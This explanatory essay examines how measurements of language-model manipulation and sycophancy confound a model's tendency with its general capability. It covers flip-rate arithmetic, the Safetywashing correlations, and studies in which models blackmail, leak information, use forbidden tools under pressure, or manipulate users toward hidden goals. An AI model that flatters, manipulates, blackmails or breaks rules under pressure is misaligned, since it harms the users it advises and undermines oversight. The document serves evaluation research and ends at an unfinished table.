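# Separating the tendency to manipulate from general capability in measurements of language models

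## What is the difference between being able to manipulate and tending to?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chat assistants on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text. People consult these assistants about their health, their savings and how to vote. A reply can change a person's mind through good reasons, but also through flattery, fear or a false statement the reader can't check. So developers and outside researchers test models for flattery, deception and persuasion, often when a new version comes out, and publish the results as scores.

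Such a score depends on both the model's capability and its propensity. Capability is what the model can do when it tries, such as answering correctly or arguing well. Propensity, or tendency, is how often the model behaves in a given way when it could do otherwise. For example, an honest locksmith can open most of the front doors in a town but opens none of them uninvited. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) define the two terms in nearly these words in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of models under pressure, makes the same distinction between what a model can do and what it would do if it had dangerous tools.

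In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) treat more capability as always helpful, whereas a propensity can do harm if it is too weak or too strong. For example, a model that always yields when a user objects is worthless as an adviser, but one that never yields will dismiss a user who has found a real mistake. A test that counts every change of answer as a fault will therefore penalise some good behaviour.

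### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly as any influence on a belief or action that a person could in principle resist, and divides it by method. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, which means planting false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

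*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on this distinction and adds a useful test for it. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. The distinction is easier to define than to apply to a transcript. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation.

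Both papers also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm whenever it occurs, even if it doesn't influence the person, because it fails to respect their reasoning. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's belief or behaviour changes and the change is bad for someone. Rational persuasion can also cause outcome harm. For example, a parent may accept sound advice about a nutritious meal without knowing that their child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

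Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. Efficacy is how far a model's output changes what people believe or do, by whatever means. They measure it by comparing participants who talked with the model against participants who read static cards. They call it "persuasive" efficacy because it counts changes of position whether they resulted from a manipulative cue or a good argument. In their experiments, higher propensity did not reliably go with higher efficacy.

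Sycophancy is a narrower behaviour in which a model shifts an answer or judgement towards what the user seems to want, without new evidence. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that added a line to multiple-choice medical questions in which the user wrote, "I am a medical expert and I think the answer is x", with x a wrong option. Accuracy fell heavily, although the line claimed authority and gave no medical reason. El-Sayed and colleagues list sycophancy among the features by which a model builds trust and rapport. This links it to manipulation, because the user gets their own opinion back and may take it for independent confirmation. In practice, it is easy to overlook the condition "without new evidence". Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a model under pushback may re-examine the question and correct itself, or may simply capitulate,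 and that the usual flip rate (how often the answer changes) counts both.

The people at risk of manipulation include those who rate a model's replies during training, who may never have asked it for advice. Developers commonly train models on ratings from people, or from another model standing in for them, and the training makes replies like the highly rated ones more frequent. It therefore reinforces replies that win approval by agreeing or sounding sure just as it reinforces correct ones, even if nobody planned this. El-Sayed and colleagues cite earlier work that ties such training to false confidence and sycophancy. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding by Williams and colleagues that models optimised for user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users into giving good ratings while behaving properly with others.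 A new generation of models may have had more or different training of this kind, so developers want to know whether it manipulates more than the last one did. They also have a regulatory reason to compare models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, a developer may forgo independent outside evaluation of a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. To claim this, the developer must compare the models' scores on capability benchmarks and know of no difference in propensity that would materially raise the risk.

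### Three factors

Suppose that harm means the number of occasions on which a model successfully manipulates someone. It is then a product:

harm = opportunities × share of opportunities taken × success rate when taken

An opportunity is an occasion on which the model could either manipulate or refrain. With N opportunities, A attempts and S successes, the equation is N × (A/N) × (S/A), which equals S by arithmetic alone. The middle factor, A/N, is the propensity. The last factor, S/A, depends on how well the model argues and reads people, and also on who is listening. The equation treats every success as equally bad, so measuring harm properly would also require weighting successes by severity.

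The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three similar conditions for a different danger, the loss of human control over AI: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. The European Commission lists the capability to manipulate, the tendency to do so, and circumstances such as the number of users under separate headings. Neither document multiplies these factors, but doing so is useful because it shows how little we can learn about any one factor from a change in the total.

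Suppose an old model has a million conversations in which it could manipulate someone. It tries to in 2% of them, or 20,000 conversations, and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. Its successor has the same number of such conversations and attempts manipulation at the same rate, but it writes better and succeeds in 20% of its attempts.

| | Opportunities | Share taken | Success rate when taken | Attempts | Successes |
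|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000,000 | 2% | 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| New model | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20% | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| New model, retrained | 1,000,000 | 1% | 40% | 10,000 | 4,000 |

The total has doubled, but the tendency has not changed. A headline calling the new model twice as manipulative would be wrong about the model's behaviour, though right that twice as many people were harmed. The process harm, which needs only an attempt, is unchanged at 20,000. In the last row, the developer has halved the tendency by retraining, but the model is now four times as effective as the original, so the success count does not reflect the lower tendency. The remedies also differ, since retraining targets the share of opportunities the model takes, while warnings to users, fact-checking and limits on access target the success rate or the number of opportunities.

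Some tests are designed to measure how often a model attempts to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) have one model play the persuader, another play a user who disagrees, and a third judge whether the persuader's latest message attempts to persuade. The 600 topics range from harmless facts to incitement. They argue that an attempt that fails on one listener may work on another, and that models can make many attempts cheaply. However, the persuader is explicitly told to persuade, so the test measures willingness to comply, and a model's behavior when nobody has asked it to manipulate could be quite different. Akbulut and colleagues address this by comparing a condition in which the instructions call for manipulative cues with one in which the model receives only a goal.

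A model's propensity to manipulate can also affect its score on a test meant to measure capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe that a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. An evaluator who saw only the low score could wrongly conclude that the system lacked the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, says that judging whether a dangerous capability will cause harm requires assessing the propensity to use it. It calls the science of evaluating both nascent, which is fair given how easily one can be mistaken for the other.

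### How capability gets into a score

Few tests measure the whole product. Most give a model a fixed set of questions or conversations and report one percentage. Capability can change that percentage in at least five ways while the propensity stays the same.

- The model knows more answers, so it has more correct ones to give up under pressure. This pushes a flip rate up if the test divides by all the questions.
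- It reads better what the user wants, including from hints that a weaker model would miss. This pushes a sycophancy score up.
- It is more firmly confident of what it knows, and pushback moves it less. This pushes a sycophancy score down.
- It produces better arguments. This pushes up any score based on changed minds, and can push up sycophancy too where yielding requires a plausible justification.
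- Its errors are harder to spot. This pushes the score up if the test counts people who accept a wrong answer, and down if the test counts the errors or tricks that an evaluator notices.

Some researchers rule out the first route by their choice of questions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) computes its sycophancy rate on a standard knowledge test using only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the experimenters reorder the options.

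*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports a small experiment on 100 hard arithmetic problems, each with a wrong hint attached. The older GPT-3.5 never followed the hint, while the far stronger GPT-5.1 followed it in eight cases. The paper's explanation is that a model has to be fairly capable to construct a plausible justification that leads from its working to the wrong number. GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24 to 32% of the time on an easier set of problems, so its zero on the hard set doesn't show that it resists wrong hints in general. Eight cases are few, and the explanation is an interpretation of the counts, but the reversal between hard and easy problems is what one would expect if difficulty were driving the score.

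There is more evidence on confidence. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers from each model to each of 240 short moral stories to see where its verdict was settled, then replayed the exchange with and without a line of pushback. Across ten recent models, a mildly worded opposing opinion moved the verdict about 40 percentage points more on stories where the answers had clearly split than on stories where all 21 agreed. Consistent with this, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models were swayed more often when their first answer had been wrong, which suggests that they were unsure of it. A more capable model will presumably be sure of more answers and so yield less often overall, but this is an inference from differences between questions to differences between models. Certainty also protects only partly. In the three models that the opposing opinion moved most, stories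 with unanimous answers still accounted for about half of the total effect, because there were so many of them.

Confidence also affects readers, who tend to trust confident-sounding output uncritically, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The same advance could then lower a model's sycophancy score, because the model keeps its position when users disagree, and raise its efficacy score, because readers are more easily persuaded. Better arguments also raise efficacy, by legitimate means. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the factual richness of the replies was a main driver of persuasion, so a better-informed model may change more minds without manipulating anyone.

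Because the routes pull in both directions, studies of model size disagree, as expected. El-Sayed and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which larger models were more sycophantic, even about wrong arithmetic. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models are more accurate and less sycophantic. Both results can be correct, because the studies differ in their models, questions and wording of the user's opinion, and the dominant route may differ too.

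Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that common tests of tendencies conflate propensity with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty. This measurement fault leaves open how closely the two properties are related in models; *PropensityBench* found general capability largely decoupled from safety propensity. But propensity cannot be inferred from a single headline rate. If a sycophancy rate rises from 10% to 12% between two generations, training may have made the new model more inclined to please, or the model may start with more correct answers that it can then abandon, or it may detect hints that its predecessor missed. A rate that stays at 10% is no easier to interpret, since firmer knowledge could offset a greater inclination to please.

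## Do manipulation scores simply track general capability?

Manipulation scores do not consistently track general capability. If they did, a model's results on capability tests would already predict its manipulation score, and there would be little point in running the manipulation tests. Scores on several well-known safety tests rise almost in step with general capability. But on tests of sycophancy and ruthless behaviour, the more capable models of 2023 and 2024 tended to do worse. Among newer models, the direction of the relation varies by developer.

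In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely dozens of safety benchmarks follow general capability. They use the title word to mean presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. One of their examples is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Its ambiguous questions leave the answer open, so a model can fall back on a stereotype. Its disambiguated questions supply the missing information, which makes them ordinary reading comprehension, and the benchmark's designers included them only as a comparison. Scores on the disambiguated questions had a 76.8% correlation with general capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for presenting disambiguated scores as evidence of safety, since almost any more capable model would score higher on those questions.

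### From exam results to one correlation

The method needs one number for each model's general ability, which Ren and colleagues call the capabilities score. They computed it in four steps.

1. They ran 26 open chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover mathematics, medical exam questions, logic and common sense. The models included Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen 1.5. The results form a table, the benchmark matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
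2. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the others.
3. They looked for the set of weights, one per benchmark, that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. These weights are the first principal component, and they must have a total length of 1 (their squares add up to 1), since otherwise one could widen the spread without limit by enlarging them all.
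4. They multiplied each model's rescaled results by the weights and added them up. The total is the model's capabilities score.

With two benchmarks that tend to rise together, both weights are 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both scores 2/√2, or about 1.41, while a model one above on the first and one below on the second scores 0. With 12 benchmarks, the benchmarks that best separate the models get more weight. The resulting score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and are meaningful only relative to the other models in the set.

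Ren and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on this scale with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A made-up example with five models shows the calculation.

| Model | Capability rank (5 = most capable) | Safety rank (5 = safest) | Difference | Squared |
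|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squares add up to 36. For n models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. Ren and colleagues would report this as a capabilities correlation of −80% for the benchmark.

They used two comparisons to judge what counts as a high correlation. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that aim to measure much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their own capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is in that range is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. They treated anything below 40% as low, a convention with no derivation behind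 it. Twenty-six models are also too few to tell reliably whether a correlation near 40% falls above or below that cutoff, because the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 40% runs from roughly 0 to 70%.

Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to follow capability closely. Four results matter most for manipulation.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Capabilities correlation | Bearing on manipulation |
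|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | None directly, since it tests moral knowledge |
| TruthfulQA | Pick the true answer where many people believe a false one | 81.2% | Slight, since a wrong answer may be an honest mistake |
| MACHIAVELLI | Play text adventure games that record harm and power-seeking | −49.9% | Partial, since the victims are characters in a story |
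| Sycophancy | Answer questions to which the user has a preferred answer | −66.8% | Close, since it tests for telling users what they want to hear |

### What the minus sign means

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −66.8% between general capability and scores on a test of sycophancy. They oriented every score so that higher meant safer, so the negative correlation means that the more capable models gave the sycophantic answer more often. The correlation with the amount of computation used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models, was also −66.8%.

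Under the rule that anything below 40% is low, sycophancy's correlation of −66.8% is low too, and Ren and colleagues describe it that way in places. This suits their purpose, because a developer can't safetywash with a score that gets worse as models grow. But the sign doesn't matter when checking whether a sycophancy score is free of capability. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that goes with the other, which is about 45% for sycophancy. A positive correlation of the same size would distort a comparison between two generations of models just as much, in the other direction.

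Ren and colleagues suggest a pattern in these four results. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, which more capable models do better, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test record what a model does. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this pattern, because a test meant to measure behaviour may still depend on capability, and only measurement can show whether it does. Their sycophancy test illustrates the problem.

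They took its questions from a 2022 collection by Perez and colleagues, in which language models wrote the test items. According to their appendix, they treated the non-sycophantic answer as correct, so a model's score is in effect the share of questions on which it did not give the user's preferred answer. The scoring does not measure whether the model had worked out what the user preferred.

Differences in capability alone could produce a trend in safety scores. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and any model that detects the user's preference gives the preferred answer 80% of the time. A model that misses the preference gives that answer half the time by chance. A weak model that detects the preference in 20% of questions then gives the user's answer in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56% of cases. A strong model that detects it in 90% of questions gives the user's answer in 0.9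 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% of cases. The safety score, which is the share of answers that don't match the user's preference, drops from 44% to 23%, even though both models follow the preferences they detect at the same rate.

Ren and colleagues' results for 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as chat assistants, give this explanation some support. The correlation for sycophancy was −65.6%, almost the same as for the chat models. If the trend is equally strong in models that haven't been trained on people's approval, that training can't be its whole cause. A better predictor of text should be better at inferring from a user's words which answer fits them, and this alone would produce more agreement. But the base models may also have picked up a habit of agreement from the conversations in their training text, and larger models may have learned it more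 thoroughly. The correlation alone can't separate these two explanations. Separating them would require asking each model which answer the user prefers and scoring sycophancy only where the model identifies that answer correctly.

Users of the stronger model were worse off because it repeated their own opinion back to more of them. This is true whether the model was more inclined to agree with users or was better at inferring their views.

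### A metric with capability built in

Sometimes a score correlates with general capability because of the formula used to calculate it. Ren and colleagues show this with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 70 of them are right.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability that a model gave and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. If c is the model's confidence in its chosen answer and p is the share of answers that are right at that level of confidence, the score splits into two parts:

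Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is calibration error. The second, which Ren and colleagues call the refinement term, does not depend on the model's confidence. It shrinks as p approaches 1, so a model can lower it by being right more often. Suppose a weak model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and a strong model is always 99% confident and right 90% of the time.

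| | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Strong model | 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

The weak model is perfectly calibrated and the strong one is overconfident, yet the strong model has a much better Brier score. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the square root of the first term alone, ranks their calibration correctly, with 0 for the weak model and 0.09 for the strong one.

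The same thing happened with real models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error. (Both figures are correlations with accuracy on the same exam, not with the capabilities score.) In image-recognition models the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. The separation is less clear on other exams. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, the figure for RMS calibration error reached 47.9%, above the paper's own cutoff for a low correlation. Taking the accuracy term out of the formula therefore removes one way that capability affects the score, but a capable model may still be better at judging its own certainty.

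The Brier score works well for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy then barely changes, but it is misleading for comparing different models. A flip rate that divides by all questions has the same weakness.

Ren and colleagues prefer to build the control for capability into the test, as the RMS calibration error does, rather than rely on people to apply it afterwards. They note that early work on image recognition proposed robustness scores adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually returned to raw scores. MASK, a later honesty benchmark, attempts a built-in control by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. When a test already exists, the alternative is to adjust its results statistically for a capability score.

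### Objections to the correlations

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* presented its authors' results on a forum, and readers raised several objections in the comments.

One reader asked what the paper meant by "slope", a term that one of its diagrams pairs with correlation without explaining it. The reader took it to mean how steeply a benchmark's score rises with capability, and found the pairing confusing because the two measures are related. However, a benchmark can have a high correlation and a small slope. If ten models scored 50.0, 50.1 and so on up to 50.9, in order of capability, the rank correlation would be 100%, but no developer could advertise a gain of less than one point as a breakthrough in safety. The reader proposed reporting how much scores vary between models alongside the correlation, or using the slope alone. One author largely agreed, explaining that the team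 had chosen correlations to have a standard measure across benchmarks, and that variation between models was the more natural way to express the point about slopes. This weakens the MACHIAVELLI result in particular. Its correlation is −49.9%, but Ren and colleagues note that scores on it hardly changed from model to model, so the more capable models were only slightly worse.

A second objection is that a correlation across models depends on which models happen to exist. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, because their developers knew more by then. A safety score could therefore rise with capability although neither causes the other. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation between capability and scores on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge would change, even if the questions stayed the same. Someone could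 also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing which models to include.

The paper's appendix contains evidence for this objection. When Ren and colleagues tried human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful replies, resistance had a correlation of −79.2% with capability in base models but only −31.4% in chat models. Chat training evidently changed the relation considerably. The results also depend heavily on how increasing size affected one company's design, because eight of the 26 chat models are Qwen 1.5 in different sizes.

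In reply, an author accepted that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal link and might not persist in more capable models or after new safety techniques. The author defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which problems will remain as models grow, and added that the method makes most sense within one class of models, or even one family. This last point is a considerable concession because the headline figures pool eight families.

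The same reader asked why the paper used a principal component instead of an average of the capability benchmarks. The reply was that the component gives more weight to the benchmarks that separate models best, and that an average would probably lead to similar conclusions. This seems right, given how strongly the benchmarks agree.

A footnote in the post says that TruthfulQA had seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models but became more closely tied later, and that it is reasonable to predict the same for sycophancy. If that prediction were right, the correlation would rise from −66.8% past zero, and the most capable models would become the least sycophantic. The original data could not confirm this, because the prediction was about models that did not exist yet.

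### Newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked a similar question about more recent models. They started with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organisations, and ran them on four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. R-Judge tests how well a model judges whether recorded agent sessions were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys hostile instructions planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether it will carry out harmful tasks. All four concern safety in general, and none measures manipulation of a person.

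An additional test, the closest in the study to manipulation, uses fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent can blackmail someone or leak information. Blackmail is a borderline case of manipulation because it works through threats, and leaking information isn't manipulation. Wang and colleagues scored each model on how often it avoided both across 100 decisions, so a higher score is again safer. To measure capability, they combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In July 2026 they added newer models in two rounds.

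| Models | Number | Correlation of capability with avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| First panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| First round of additions | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second round of additions | 13 | +0.01 |
| Both rounds together | 19 | +0.07 |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

In the first panel, the more capable models tended to behave worse, much as with sycophancy in 2024. Among the 19 later models there was no trend. The results are too uncertain to conclude that developers fixed the problem between generations. The 95% intervals for the first panel (−0.85 to +0.09), for all 40 models (−0.54 to +0.22), and for the change between the two (−0.25 to +0.78) all include zero. The data are compatible with a real improvement, with a weak negative trend that never changed, and with no trend at any time.

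Wang and colleagues found that correlations across small groups of models can be unreliable. Their first seven models showed an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A finding that smarter models manipulate more could therefore be due to chance if it rests on only half a dozen models.

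The results within single organisations are more revealing, and they differ in direction. Among OpenAI's eight models, the more capable ones avoided blackmail and leaks more often (+0.59), as did Anthropic's (+0.71, five models). The trend went the other way at Qwen (−0.90, five models), Google (−0.60), Meta (−0.40) and Mistral (−1.00), the last three with four models each. The average, weighted by the number of models, is close to zero (−0.14) because large opposing trends cancel. Each trend rests on very few models. Four models would fall into exactly reverse order by chance once in 24 times, so Mistral's −1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks.

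Models of similar capability also differed widely from one developer to another. OpenAI's o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had roughly equal exam results but avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. After removing the part of the ranking that capability predicts, Wang and colleagues found that differences between organisations accounted for about a third of the remaining variation by their adjusted measure. They don't claim that the developer causes the difference, and the exams may miss the kind of ability that agents need. Still, the gap between 99% and 19% is hard to explain if the score measures only capability.

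These findings support the forum objection about the choice of models. A pooled correlation depends on how many models each developer contributes and what each developer was training for at the time. More capable models would appear to manipulate less in a panel made up mainly of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and more in one made up of Qwen and Mistral models. Wang and colleagues did check whether the mix of organisations explained the weaker trend in their larger panel, and found that it didn't, since subsets with the original mix gave a median of −0.17.

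The audit also found two more metrics with capability built in, or nearly so. On R-Judge, the official score correlated at +0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless sessions that a model correctly called harmless, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only +0.16. Whether R-Judge "tracks capability" therefore depends on which of these one reports. The official score is also flawed because a program that labels every session unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

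On AgentHarm, an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets credit for safety, so incompetence can be mistaken for restraint. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest and had the second-lowest GPQA result. But Mistral-Nemo, which had the lowest GPQA result, scored poorly for safety, so incompetence doesn't guarantee a good safety score.

### Taking ability out of the choice

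*PropensityBench* tries to avoid this problem through its task design. Each task gives the model a job and two tools for doing it, one safe and one that the rules forbid. The forbidden tool needs no input, so even a weak model can use it. The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the error isn't its fault. The model then receives up to 12 messages that put increasing pressure on it to finish, for example by announcing a closer deadline or a bigger financial loss. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point.

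When the researchers asked them directly, the models described the forbidden tool as off limits in more than 99% of cases on average, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the failures. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 still used the tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. Qwen 3 8B, a far smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, used it in 75.2%.

Across the 12 models, the correlation between safety and general capability was about 0.10, with capability measured by rating on LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The paper's text describes the correlation as slightly favourable to capable models, but the caption of the corresponding plot seems to give the opposite direction. This discrepancy hardly matters at 0.10. The small sample is a bigger problem, because the usual 95% interval with only 12 models runs from about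 −0.5 to +0.6. The paper's conclusion that capability is largely decoupled from propensity fairly describes these 12 models, but the sample could easily hide a moderate relation in either direction.

The scenarios cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and AI systems that copy themselves or gain resources. A model that resists pressure to misuse a laboratory tool may still flatter its users, so this is evidence about safety in general. The result shows that a test can separate models sharply without ranking them by ability.

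### A test of manipulation itself

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured manipulation directly in *CogManip*. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a user seeks advice on matters such as a purchase, a life decision or an emotional problem. Each of 13 models played the assistant for four turns, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the user. GPT-4o also rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail. The manipulation score is the sum of these ratings.

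Four models had average manipulation scores above 30 points: Gemini-3.1-pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Yue and colleagues compared the scores with Arena ratings from the same website that *PropensityBench* used, which were available for 12 of the models. The five models rated above 1420 were these four and GPT-5.4, which had the second-highest rating (1468) but a much lower manipulation score. Yue and colleagues conclude that stronger general capability may raise the potential for manipulation, and that GPT-5.4's training may have broken the link.

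If manipulation scores were unrelated to ratings, the four highest scorers would all be among the five top-rated models only about once in a hundred times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a link, because Yue and colleagues could see the scores when they set the cutoff at 1420, just below DeepSeek's rating of 1424. The highly rated models are also mostly recent, so their age and their developers' training methods may explain part of the pattern. GPT-5.4 at least shows that a high rating doesn't guarantee a high manipulation score.

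A bigger problem is that the score may measure more than a tendency to manipulate. Each model had instructions to pursue a hidden goal, such as steering the user towards a particular option, without ever mentioning it. It also received a description of the user's weaknesses. Before every reply, it had to write a plan for reaching the goal, which the judge could read but the simulated user could not. A high score may therefore also reflect willingness to follow orders or skill in carrying them out, both of which probably improve with general capability.

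The scoring rules add to the problem. Two of the 15 strategies are hiding a guiding aim behind a neutral manner and appearing to share the user's goals while having concealed intentions. Both were among the three most frequent, with averages above 3 points. A model that obeyed the order to keep its goal secret had already partly met the criteria for both. The judge also had instructions to find as many strategies as possible and not to give zeros lightly. Its ratings agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, with a correlation of 0.459. GPT-5.4 wrote the shortest plans of all 13 models, which may have left the judge with less to find, although several other low scorers wrote long ones.

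In a further experiment, Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first. Its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. The main results therefore describe how these models behave when instructed to steer people. This is a realistic danger, since a company could deploy an assistant with such instructions, but the results are weak evidence of how often the same models would manipulate a user unprompted.

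Some of the apparent link between capability and manipulation could come from using Arena ratings to measure capability. These ratings are based on people's votes for the reply they like better. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 62.1% between Arena ratings and their capabilities score, so the two are related but not interchangeable. If voters favour replies that flatter them or sound sure, an ingratiating model gets a higher rating without being more able. Flattery was one of the three strategies that the judge recorded most often in *CogManip*, so voters may have rewarded the same behaviour that the test counts as a fault.

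## Why can a model that knows more look more sycophantic?

A model can only give up a correct answer if it had one. When a test divides the number of correct answers given up by the total number of questions, a model that knows more than its predecessor can therefore score as more sycophantic even if it yields no more readily.

Suppose a test has N questions. The model answers C of them correctly and gives up L of those under pressure. The raw flip rate is L/N and the conditional flip rate is L/C. Since L/N = (C/N) × (L/C),

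raw flip rate = a × f

where a is the model's accuracy before the pressure and f is its conditional flip rate. This is true by definition and assumes nothing about how models behave. If f is 20%, a model with 50% accuracy has a raw flip rate of 10% and a model with 60% accuracy has one of 12%.

Between two generations, the proportional changes in accuracy and in the conditional rate multiply to give the change in the raw rate. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, a factor of 1.5, the conditional rate has to fall by a third just to keep the raw rate level. The distortion has a limit because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Further knowledge can raise the raw rate by at most a factor of 1.19 if the old model scored 84%, but by up to 2.5 if it scored 40%. The distortion is therefore worst on hard tests, where the old model knew little.

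### Two Llama models

*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* contains an almost perfect real example. The experimenters gave models of different sizes multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA collection. They asked each question once without a hint, then three more times with the line "I think the correct answer is x", where x was a different wrong option each time. The conditional flip rate is the share of these hints that the model followed on questions it had answered correctly without a hint.

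Llama 8B answered 63.47% of the plain questions correctly, and the larger Llama 70B answered 84.13% correctly. Both had a conditional flip rate of 0.23, so their raw rates are 0.6347 × 0.23 = 14.6% and 0.8413 × 0.23 = 19.3%. By the raw rate, the larger model looks about a third more sycophantic, even though both models flipped the same share of their correct answers.

Accuracy fell by 7.6 points for the smaller Llama model and 11.2 for the larger, a loss nearly 50% greater. These losses are smaller than the products of accuracy and flip rate, partly because a hint can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Such corrections can't explain the whole difference. When the user claimed to be a medical expert, the largest Qwen 3 model had a product of 34.8% and a loss of 24.8 points, so hints would have had to correct its answers to about 10% of all questions, but it had answered only 8.4% wrongly.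 The published accuracies and flip rates probably average over different sets of trials. The two Llama models can still be compared, because the same procedure produced both of their losses.

Accuracy loss can also hide an improvement. The plain hint lowered the accuracy of the smallest and largest Qwen 3 models by 5.2 points each, but the smallest lost 28% of its correct answers and the largest lost 9%.

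### What each measure divides by

Every flip measure uses some of the four cells in this table.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | Kept | Lost |
| **Wrong at first** | Gained | Still wrong |

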